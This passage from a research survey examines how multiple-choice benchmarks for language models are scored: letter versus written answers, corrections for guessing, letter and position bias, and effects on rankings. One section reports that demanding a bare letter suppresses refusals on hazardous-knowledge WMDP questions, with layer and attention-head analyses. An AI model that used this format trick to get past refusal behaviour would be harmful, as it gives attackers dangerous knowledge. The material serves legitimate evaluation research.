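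Even when a reply's first token is an option letter, that letter may not be the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". A letter-scoring program would count the first token, the article "A", as a choice of option A.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before rescaling, and call the sum the option mass. They treat a median option mass below one half over a test as a warning. Their main experiment shows how badly rescaled probabilities can mislead. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 models tended to answer the quoted question before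 giving the forecast. In one set of 120 prompts, the median option mass for Qwen3 4B was about $10^{-15}$.

A scoring program could still rescale those five tiny probabilities and report a forecast. Guo and colleagues compared such forecasts with whether a reader model answered correctly. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the average over three Qwen3 models was 0.493. The average rose to 0.615 when the program began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the probabilities after those words.

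But the score can still be informative when the option mass is small. In another of their tests, a program asked Qwen3 models whether their own answers to MMLU questions were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in eight billion or less, yet comparing the two still separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.660. An evaluator can therefore use the option mass to see that the model was about to write something else, but has to compare the remaining probabilities with known answers to find out whether they are informative.

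### Which answer is more stable?

If an answer changes when the same options appear in a different order, it is weak evidence of knowledge. *Look at the Text* tests both kinds of answer for this by shuffling the options, introducing typing errors and swapping words, and then measuring how much the answers vary. The measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the model gave answer $i$. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it divides its answers equally among four options. With shuffled options, the average entropies were:

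| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy, letter | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers are clearly more stable than the chosen letters for the three models with high mismatch rates, and equally stable for Mistral. Typing errors and swapped words gave the same pattern, with lower entropies. Adding three more options, including "I don't know", changed the chosen letter on up to almost 70% of the questions, depending on the model.

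*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* defends probability scoring by claiming the opposite, that the order and phrasing of the options mainly affect written answers and that comparing probabilities reduces the effect. The results for Gemma and Llama 2 contradict this as a general rule.

A model can also appear stable because it refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 "moral scenarios" questions, so its written replies show no preference for any option position. Refusals may also explain some of its low entropy elsewhere. The gap for Gemma is better evidence that written choices are steadier, because Gemma rarely answered outside the list of options.

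### Errors in reading the written answer

Scoring written answers is accurate only if the chosen option is extracted correctly from each reply. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 replies in total from eight models with one to eight billion parameters, and note which option, if any, each reply gave. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which contains 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked for mistakes. Molfese and colleagues then compared the human readings with three automatic methods: letter scoring, a set of 18 search patterns, and xFinder, a language model that other researchers had trained to extract answers.

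They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Multiplied by 100, the results were as follows. The xFinder column refers to the larger of its two versions.

| Prompt | Letter | Patterns | xFinder | Human readers with each other |
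|---|---|---|---|---|
| No required format | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning before the answer | – | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Required answer format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Letter scoring agrees least with the human readers under every prompt where it can be used, but the difference is small when the prompt fixes the answer format. Every automatic method does worse when the model may write freely, and both extraction methods do worst when the model reasons before answering. The human readers hardly differ from one another in any setting, so most replies contain a recognisable choice, even if the software misses or misreads it.

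A scoring method can agree better with human readers and still give a lower accuracy. With no required format, average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 58.3% by letter, 57.8% with the search patterns and 59.7% with xFinder. The patterns agreed with the human readers much better than the letters did, but they found no answer in 5.5% of replies, and each of these counted as wrong. When the models reasoned first, the patterns found no answer in 8.2% of replies. Part of the advantage of letter scoring in such comparisons is that it always produces an answer.

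For Llama 2 7B, the gap between the letter and the written answer was much smaller here than in *My Answer is C* (44.4% by letter against 46.1% with xFinder). One likely reason is that Molfese and colleagues placed "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply before reading the probabilities, which prevented the model from opening with "Sure!". The two studies also used different selections of questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that mismatches arise partly because the program looks for the letter in the wrong place.

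The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies. Of these, 23 were self-contradictory, 15 were cut off at the length limit, 12 did not fit the question or its options, 6 were refusals because of the topic or a lack of knowledge, and 2 paired an option with the wrong letter. Self-contradiction is the hardest of these for software to detect. The larger xFinder model flagged as invalid only 1.9% of 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another, and 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that supported several options at once.

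xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. In one test it received a text that listed all the options and stated that one was correct, without naming it. The proper result was "no valid answer", but the larger model chose an option for 58.9% of the questions, and 68.2% of those choices were correct. Guessing among four options would have given about 25%. When an evaluator uses a language model to extract answers, that model's own knowledge can therefore end up in the score of the model under test.

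Simple scoring rules make larger and more obvious errors. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and scored the same stored replies in several ways. One model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to equal the correct letter and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it, because the model tended to give the letter and then keep writing.

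### Models of 2025 and 2026

The same audit scored eight open-weight models both by letter and by written answer on two benchmarks. RedSage-Bench has 30,000 cybersecurity questions. MMLU-CS is the set of 100 computer security questions from MMLU, so each question changes the score by one percentage point.

| Model | RedSage-Bench, letter | RedSage-Bench, written | MMLU-CS, letter | MMLU-CS, written |
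|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8% | 85.1% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 49% | 36% |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B | 84.1% | 85.9% | 87% | 87% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 73.8% | 79.0% | 83% | 66% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 80% | 80% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85% | 81% |

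On RedSage-Bench, a model's letter score and written-answer score are usually close, with a median difference of 2.8 points, but there are large exceptions. Gemma 4 scores almost 41 points higher by letter than by written answer, and Qwen3.6 scores almost 27 points lower.

Gemma 4's low written score probably reflects faulty output more than missing knowledge, so the letters gave a better picture of what it knew than its replies did. In other parts of the audit it repeated the placeholder "ANSWER: X" until it ran out of space, or wrote the same string of digits again and again. On another cybersecurity test, SecEval, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 78.3% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and the answer extraction. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, but letter scoring reads its probabilities before that reasoning begins, which would explain a low letter score on RedSage-Bench.

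But the gap is reversed for Qwen3.6 on MMLU-CS, where it scores 80% by letter and 57% in writing. None of the eight models scores higher in writing on that test, whereas the written scores were higher in all the 2024 results on MMLU. An evaluator therefore cannot work out one score from the other by adding a fixed correction, even for a single model.

The two methods can also agree closely. In their forecasting experiment, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters answer questions about 240 reading passages. Whenever a program could extract an answer from the written reply, that answer matched the most probable letter. The prompt asked for a letter and the replies were short, so the result does not carry over to replies with reasoning. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, treats the two methods as identical at temperature zero. They are identical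 when the most probable token is an option letter, but in the measurements for Llama 3.1 8B it often isn't.

All these comparisons involve models whose weights anyone can download. Berriche and colleagues could test only the written replies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so only the developers of such closed models can measure how well letters and replies match.

### Questions about hazardous knowledge

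The difference between knowing an answer and being willing to give it matters most on tests of dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Evaluators use it to estimate a model's hazardous knowledge, and sometimes cite the result as evidence of how safe the model is.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared two ways of asking Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B these questions. The multiple-choice version listed the options and told the model to output only a letter. The open version left the options out, so the researchers reworded 830 questions, such as those starting with "Which of the following", to make sense without a list.

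In the multiple-choice version, the model's answer was the most probable token in its whole vocabulary, unlike in ordinary letter scoring, and any token except A, B, C or D counted as a refusal. In the open version, Llama answered every question ten times and Qwen eight times, and a program searched the replies for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

Llama refused in about 10% of its open replies (3,713 of 36,680) and Qwen in 1.3% (375 of 29,344). In multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open replies. Their accuracy on the often-refused questions was about the same as on the rest, and there was no statistically significant correlation between the number of refusals and correctness.

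A WMDP score therefore measures a model's knowledge and is little evidence of its willingness to help. Training a model to refuse more dangerous requests may not change its multiple-choice accuracy at all, while successfully removing the knowledge should lower it. Neither high nor low accuracy proves whether the model would help an attacker or refuse.

The lack of refusals is an advantage when measuring knowledge. If written answers were scored and refusals marked wrong, a knowledgeable model that often refuses would look ignorant, and its score would understate the risk it would pose if someone found a way around its refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores, so that readers can see both what the model knows and how it responds when asked.

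The researchers also used the tuned lens, a technique that translates the state after each of a model's layers into a provisional prediction of the next token. When the question was multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model tended to refuse the open-ended version. The probability of a typical refusal opening, such as "I", stayed near zero at every layer. When the question was open-ended, the probability of a refusal opening rose gradually over many layers, and it went higher for questions that the model usually refused.

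Another measurement uses the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal states on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. A cosine similarity of 1 means a state points exactly in this direction, and 0 means it is unrelated. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, almost the same as the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

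These measurements show that the two processes occur under different conditions, but not that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. To test whether it does, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports a causal link, although a refusal remained very unlikely.

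The demand for a bare letter, more than the list of options, was why Llama refused less in multiple-choice form. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the probability that its response would open with a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt only listed the options, and about 0.05 when it also demanded a bare letter. Three different wordings gave the same result.

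The evidence from Qwen is weaker. Qwen also showed the early jump to a letter and the effect of the instruction, but similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both forms, and switching off the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back. Qwen refused so rarely that some comparisons used only 40 or 27 questions. The causal explanation therefore depends on one model with eight billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Asking for a single letter also does not always prevent a refusal. Llama 2 7B refused every "moral scenarios" question, even though each came with that request.

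## How much of an accuracy score can come from guessing?

On a four-option test, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores about 70% on average, so guessing adds ten percentage points. A formula from educational testing subtracts those points. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but language models can also rule out some options, favour certain letters, or find the right option without seeing the question. Guessing adds little to the scores of the strongest models, because they get few questions wrong.

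### The guessing model and its correction

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $n$ options on the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and, on average, one in $n$ of the others. Its expected accuracy $a$ is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

With $k = 0.60$ and four options, this gives 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, it gives 0.64. The scores differ by six points, although the model guesses on 40% of the questions in both cases.

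Solving the equation for $k$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n} = \frac{na - 1}{n - 1}$$

The correction can also be written in terms of right and wrong answers. If a model answers all $N$ questions, with $R$ right and $W$ wrong, then $a = R/N$ and $1 - a = W/N$, so

$$\frac{na-1}{n-1} = a - \frac{1-a}{n-1} = \frac{1}{N}\left(R - \frac{W}{n-1}\right)$$

The reason for the last expression is that a blind guess has $n-1$ ways to be wrong and one way to be right. If a model gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong on a four-option test, about 30/3 = 10 of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which leaves 60 that it got right without guessing.

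*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies scoring rules from education to 31 language models. It traces plain accuracy, which educators call number-right scoring, to Kelly in 1916. By 1936 Guilford had criticised it for encouraging students to guess when unsure. On questions with $n$ options, deducting $1/(n-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth zero points on average, because the expected gain of $1/n$ equals the expected loss. If test-takers know about the deduction in advance, it becomes negative marking and may persuade them to leave questions blank. Under letter scoring every question gets an answer, so the deduction can only change how the score is calculated.

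Some benchmarks for language models use the correction. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, gives one point for a right answer and deducts $1/(n-1)$ for a wrong one. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, applies the same formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. The correction cannot change the order of the models when every question has the same number of options, because a higher accuracy then always gives a higher corrected score. It can change the order when the number varies, because a wrong answer loses a full point on a question with two options but only a ninth of a point on one with ten.

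The correction matters most for weak models. Applied to three MMLU scores from earlier sections, it gives:

| Model | Accuracy | Corrected score | Points from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 25.9% | 1.2% | 24.7 |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 43.9% | 25.2% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, base version | 90.1% | 86.8% | 3.3 |

If this model of guessing is right, lucky guesses produced over 40% of GPT-3's correct answers but less than 4% of DeepSeek's. The correction subtracts nothing from a perfect score, like the one on the American law school admission test reported in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026).

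### How much luck varies

The formula describes the average, but a model can have more or less luck than that on a particular test. The number of correct answers in $m$ independent guesses, each with probability $p$ of success, has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{m\,p\,(1-p)}$$

For 40 blind guesses among four options, the standard deviation of the number of correct guesses is $\sqrt{40 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 2.7. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest can expect 10 lucky guesses, for an accuracy of 70%. About 95% of the time, it will get between 5 and 15 lucky guesses, so its accuracy will be between 65% and 75%.

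The correction removes only the average gain from guessing, and it magnifies the variation. Each extra point of accuracy on a four-option test raises the corrected score by 4/3 of a point, so a standard deviation of 2.7 points becomes about 3.7. The variation is small on a long test. If a model guesses on 40% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy is only about 0.23 points. But on a single MMLU subject with 100 questions, one model's lead of three or four points over another may be due to luck alone.

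To detect lucky guesses, an evaluator has to change the prompt, for example by reordering the options, and check whether the model still finds the right answer. Rerunning the same prompt does not help, because it produces the same letters. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates the probability of repeated lucky guesses. With five options, a blind guesser gets the same question right ten times out of ten with probability $(1/5)^{10}$, or about one in ten million. This assumes that the guesses are independent. A model that always chooses A when unsure would be right all ten times if the correct answer stayed at A.

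### When a model knows part of the answer

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the guessing model directly in *ArchitectureIQ*. Their questions describe a dataset and several ways of training a small neural network on it, and ask which will give the best result. They built versions with two, three, five and ten options and fitted the formula to the accuracy of four language models. The formula explained at least 94% of the variation in each language model's accuracy ($R^2 \geq 0.94$). This is limited evidence for the formula because each fit uses only five points, including the trivial case of a single option, where accuracy is always 100%.

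Another of their experiments shows how the correction can mislead. They made 25 pairs of questions in which both questions offered the same three training methods but used different datasets, chosen so that a different method won on each. Claude Opus 5 chose the same method for both datasets in all 25 pairs, and was right about one of the two in 24 pairs. It nearly always avoided the method that won on neither dataset, but its choice between the other two ignored the dataset, which determined the right answer. Its accuracy was 48%, which the correction turns into 22%. This wrongly implies that Claude knew the answers to 22% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest.

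This is partial knowledge, and it raises the success rate of guesses above $1/n$. If a model's guesses succeed with probability $g$, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)g$, and the corrected score becomes

$$k + (1-k)\,\frac{ng-1}{n-1}$$

The second term is zero only if $g = 1/n$. If the model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test can rule out two wrong options on each remaining question, it guesses right on half of those questions and scores 80%. The correction lowers this to 73%, still 13 points above the share of answers it knows. Whether those 13 points are an error depends on what the test is for, since ruling out two wrong answers takes some knowledge of the subject.

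The results in *Check The Scoreboard* give a rough idea of how much partial knowledge models have. Under its answer-until-correct rule, a model that answers wrongly is told so and tries again. On a four-option question, it earns 1 point for success at the first attempt, 2/3 at the second, 1/3 at the third and nothing at the fourth. After a wrong first answer, blind guessing among the remaining options would earn 1/3 of a point on average. GPT-4.1 answered 86.2% of 1,000 MMLU questions correctly under ordinary scoring and averaged 0.930 points under answer-until-correct. If its first attempts were equally accurate in both tests, it averaged about 0.49 points on the questions it first got wrong. The same calculation gives 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.33 for Cohere's Command R and 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

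So the stronger models often had the right answer as a close second choice, while the two weaker models' later attempts were no better than blind guesses. The calculation is only approximate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score under answer-until-correct (0.830) was lower than its ordinary accuracy (0.867), so its first attempts must have been worse under answer-until-correct. A model that is told its answer is wrong can also rethink the question, so some of the later successes may come from new reasoning.

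The correction can also subtract too much. When a wrong option is attractive, a model that does not know the answer may choose it more often than a blind guesser would. ARC's Challenge set is an extreme case. Its questions were chosen because two simple solvers failed them, and the correction would give those solvers a score of about −32%.

### Models that favour a letter or a position

The guessing model also assumes that a guess is equally likely to land on any option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested this on 20 models. From MMLU they drew samples of 1,000 questions in which each letter was correct 250 times, so an unbiased model with no other preferences would choose each letter about equally often. The actual shares for two of the models were:

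| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

Moving all the correct answers to the same letter changed the models' accuracy on MMLU. LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, and fell to 41.2% when every one was at D. The instruction-tuned Falcon 40B showed the opposite pattern, with 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied less, between 60.9% and 74.2%.

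A preference for "A" could come from the letter itself (letter bias) or from its place at the top of the list (position bias). Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that the list might start with C, and by removing them, so that the model had to choose the text of an answer. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points with the normal layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias came from the letters. Some other models, including LLaMA 30B, still had a clear position bias without letters.

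Neither a warning in the prompt nor an instruction to reason step by step removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias toward certain letters. Worked examples can reduce the bias, but they can also change its direction. LLaMA 30B tended to avoid C without examples but favoured it when given five. Zheng and colleagues propose estimating a model's preference for each letter by rearranging the options on a small sample of questions, then dividing the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by that preference.

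A fixed preference has surprisingly little effect on the average success of guesses. If a guesser chooses letter $j$ with probability $q_j$, and letter $j$ is correct on a share $p_j$ of the questions, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_j q_j\,p_j$$

When each of the $n$ letters is correct equally often, the expected score from guessing is $1/n$, whichever letters the model prefers. The distribution in MMLU is nearly even. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that A is correct on 23.1% of questions, B on 24.5%, C on 25.4% and D on 27.0%, averaged over subjects. Always answering D would therefore score about four percentage points higher than always answering A.

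Moore and colleagues measured the preference for certain letters without asking a question. Their prompt offered four options, all of them the word "choice", with the letters in every possible order. All five models they tested favoured A. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, chose A almost regardless of the question, and its MMLU accuracy was 23.1%, the same score as always answering A.

To detect such guessing, they made four versions of MMLU, each of which never puts the correct answer at one particular letter. A blind guesser with no preference still scores 25% on all of them. A model that always answers A scores zero when A is never correct and 33% on the other three. Without worked examples, the results under letter scoring were:

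| Model | Ordinary MMLU | A never correct | B never correct | C never correct | D never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

Moore and colleagues suggest using the lowest of the four scores as the model's result. For Mistral this would be 27.3%, barely above chance, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 39.3%. This measure is severe because a model with a strong letter preference gets fewer lucky guesses in its lowest score than a model that guesses evenly. It is more useful as a warning that letter preference is affecting the answers. The experiment covered only models of up to about ten billion parameters, and MMLU's usual five worked examples might have changed the preferences.

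Letter and position bias can also lower a model's score by making it miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly. *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering from scientific literature, found that a system chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question three times with the answer texts in different places, then taking the majority answer, changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. With only 50 questions, the size of the gain is uncertain, but a correction for guessing would have lowered the original score to about 79%.

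The bias is weaker in the best recent models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. The strongest, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no clear preference for the first option. But models tended to avoid the last option in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Answering without the question

Models can also pick up clues from the wording of the options. *Artifacts or Abduction*, the study that left the question out of the prompt, tested four models from 2023, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag. It chose the correct continuation 58.5% of the time without seeing the text to be continued.

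People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style can reveal the answer. T5, an older and smaller model, reached 72.1% accuracy after training on HellaSwag's options alone. The same kind of training on ARC left T5 close to the baseline, so Llama 2 probably used more than a simple pattern in the wording on ARC.

Memorised answers seemed an unlikely explanation, because the models did hardly better than the baseline when they were given the question with four blank or identical options. The appeal of individual options explained part of the success, but in several cases the models did better when they were given all four together, which lets a model detect, for instance, that three numbers are odd and one is even.

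A model given only the answer options may also infer the missing question. *Artifacts or Abduction* asked Llama 2 to write a question that fitted the options from ARC and then answer it. Among 43 cases in which the model's question had an answer among the options and the model chose the officially correct one, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original. The paper therefore warns against assuming that every correct answer given without the question comes from a shallow shortcut, but it also finds that inferring the question cannot explain all of the accuracy.

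Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. When the question was withheld, reasoning before answering improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence of how the models did it, because it may not show how a model reached its answer. Sometimes the models used a shallow clue. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer to a hidden question about exothermic reactions, which release heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini no longer found the answer.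 In other cases the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong option.

Shuffling the options does not remove these clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models 400 legal questions with the question text removed, and placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. The average accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the result for the original order. The models were responding to something in the content of the correct answers, regardless of position.

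One could replace the chance level in the correction with a model's accuracy when it sees only the options. For GPT-5 on ARC, the ordinary correction lowers an accuracy of 98.0% to 97.3%, and using its options-only accuracy of 55.7% instead would lower it to 95.5%. The larger correction probably subtracts too much, because a model is likely to recognise the right option most easily on questions it could have answered anyway. Both adjustments are small because GPT-5 makes few mistakes on ARC. The problem is greater on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, when they did not reason first, scored almost as well without the question as with it. Their ordinary scores on that test may therefore be weak evidence of whether they can answer its questions.

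A more direct remedy is to hide the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends having the model write a free answer, which a second model compares with the correct one. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a study of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance if the models did their reasoning before they saw the options. Letter scoring cannot meet this condition because it doesn't let the model write out any reasoning.

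### A test with one hundred options

Adding options is another way to reduce the effect of guessing. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked five models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. As the lists grew from 4 to 100 sentences, the chance of guessing correctly fell from 25% to 1%. They tested each of 30 misspelled sentences 1,000 times at every list length, with a new selection and order of correct sentences each time. The models wrote the number of their chosen sentence, so this was written-answer scoring.

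When the correct sentences came from the full range of difficulty, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Corrected, 4 options | Corrected, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
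| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

After correction for guessing, every model still scored lower with 100 options than with four, and EXAONE's score fell by about 62 points. The longer list also made the task harder, because the model had to tell the misspelled sentence apart from 99 others instead of three. Blind guessing accounts for only about six points of EXAONE's accuracy with four options, and for less than half a point of Gemini 3 Pro's.

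With 100 options, even a small risk of confusion adds up. Suppose each correct sentence independently has a 0.4% chance of being rated by the model as more likely to be misspelled than the sentence that actually is. With three correct sentences the model would succeed 98.8% of the time ($0.996^3$), but with 99 it would succeed only 67% of the time ($0.996^{99}$). Gemini 3 Pro's 85.7% lies between that 67% and the 98.4% that the guessing model predicts. The share $k$ of answers that a model "knows" therefore depends partly on how many wrong options the test has and how easily the model confuses them with the right one. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99.0% with 100 options when the sentences came from the easier half of the collection.

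The two weakest models on the long lists also strongly favoured early positions. An even spread would put 20% of the answers among the first 20 sentences, but HyperCLOVA X Think put 71% of its answers there and EXAONE 64%. The shares for the two Gemini models were 14% and 16%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used lists of up to 160 options, also found that most models favoured early positions, the smaller ones most strongly. The pattern remained when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the order of the list affected the models' choices more than the labels did.

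Lee and Son added irrelevant text to test whether the length of the prompt caused the drops in accuracy. On the harder lists, this changed the accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X 4.0 relatively little, which suggests that the number of similar sentences was the main problem for them. HyperCLOVA X Think was much more sensitive. With 100 options from the easier set, its accuracy varied by 47 points depending on the added text, so its low scores don't purely measure its ability to spot spelling mistakes. The experiment covers one task in one language, and drops of this size may not occur where wrong options are easier to dismiss.

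## Does the choice of scoring method change rankings and trends?

The scoring method can change both rankings and trends. On MMLU, Meta's LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by almost eight points under letter scoring but loses by four when a program compares full answers. Most rank changes involve models with similar scores, but a few models move from one end of a table to the other. The scoring method affects trends because accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, which makes accuracy harder to predict from the amount of training.

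### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The company that runs the ranking investigated. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports how eight base models scored under three programs, all with five worked examples in the prompt:

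- The original MMLU code uses letter scoring.
- HELM, Stanford University's harness, has the model generate a letter. If the most probable token is a word such as "Zygote", the model earns nothing, even if the right letter is ahead of the other three.
- The January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness compares full answers, each made up of the letter and the text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

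| Model | Letter | Generated letter | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Forcing a letter and letting the model generate one gave scores at most 2.4 points apart, and the top five models kept their order. Full-answer scoring lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 14.8 points but Falcon 40B's by only 3.1, which put Falcon first. It also raised the scores of the three weakest models by seven to ten points. Gu and colleagues later found the same pattern with OLMES, where weak models did better with answer texts and strong ones with letters. The letter scores of the three weakest models are weak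 evidence of their order, since always answering D would earn about 27%.

The prompts also differed slightly. The original code and HELM open with a line naming the subject, which the harness left out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness added "Choices:" before the options. These details must explain some of the differences in scores, because five of the eight models scored higher under HELM than under letter scoring. That could not happen with identical prompts and tokens, since a right letter that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also more probable than the other three letters.

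Hugging Face gives the example of a team that reproduces LLaMA 65B perfectly, gets 48.8% from the harness, and concludes that its training has failed because the published score is about 63.7%. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed the harness to match the original code. Hugging Face also considered choosing the method with the highest average score. It said this was the original code, although in its own figures HELM has a slightly higher average (42.6% against 42.3%). Hugging Face worried that restricting the answer to four letters might help weak models too much.

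### How far models move in other comparisons

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 models on MMLU and then changed details of the test. They measured agreement between two rankings with a rescaled version of Kendall's $\tau$,

$$k_\tau = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

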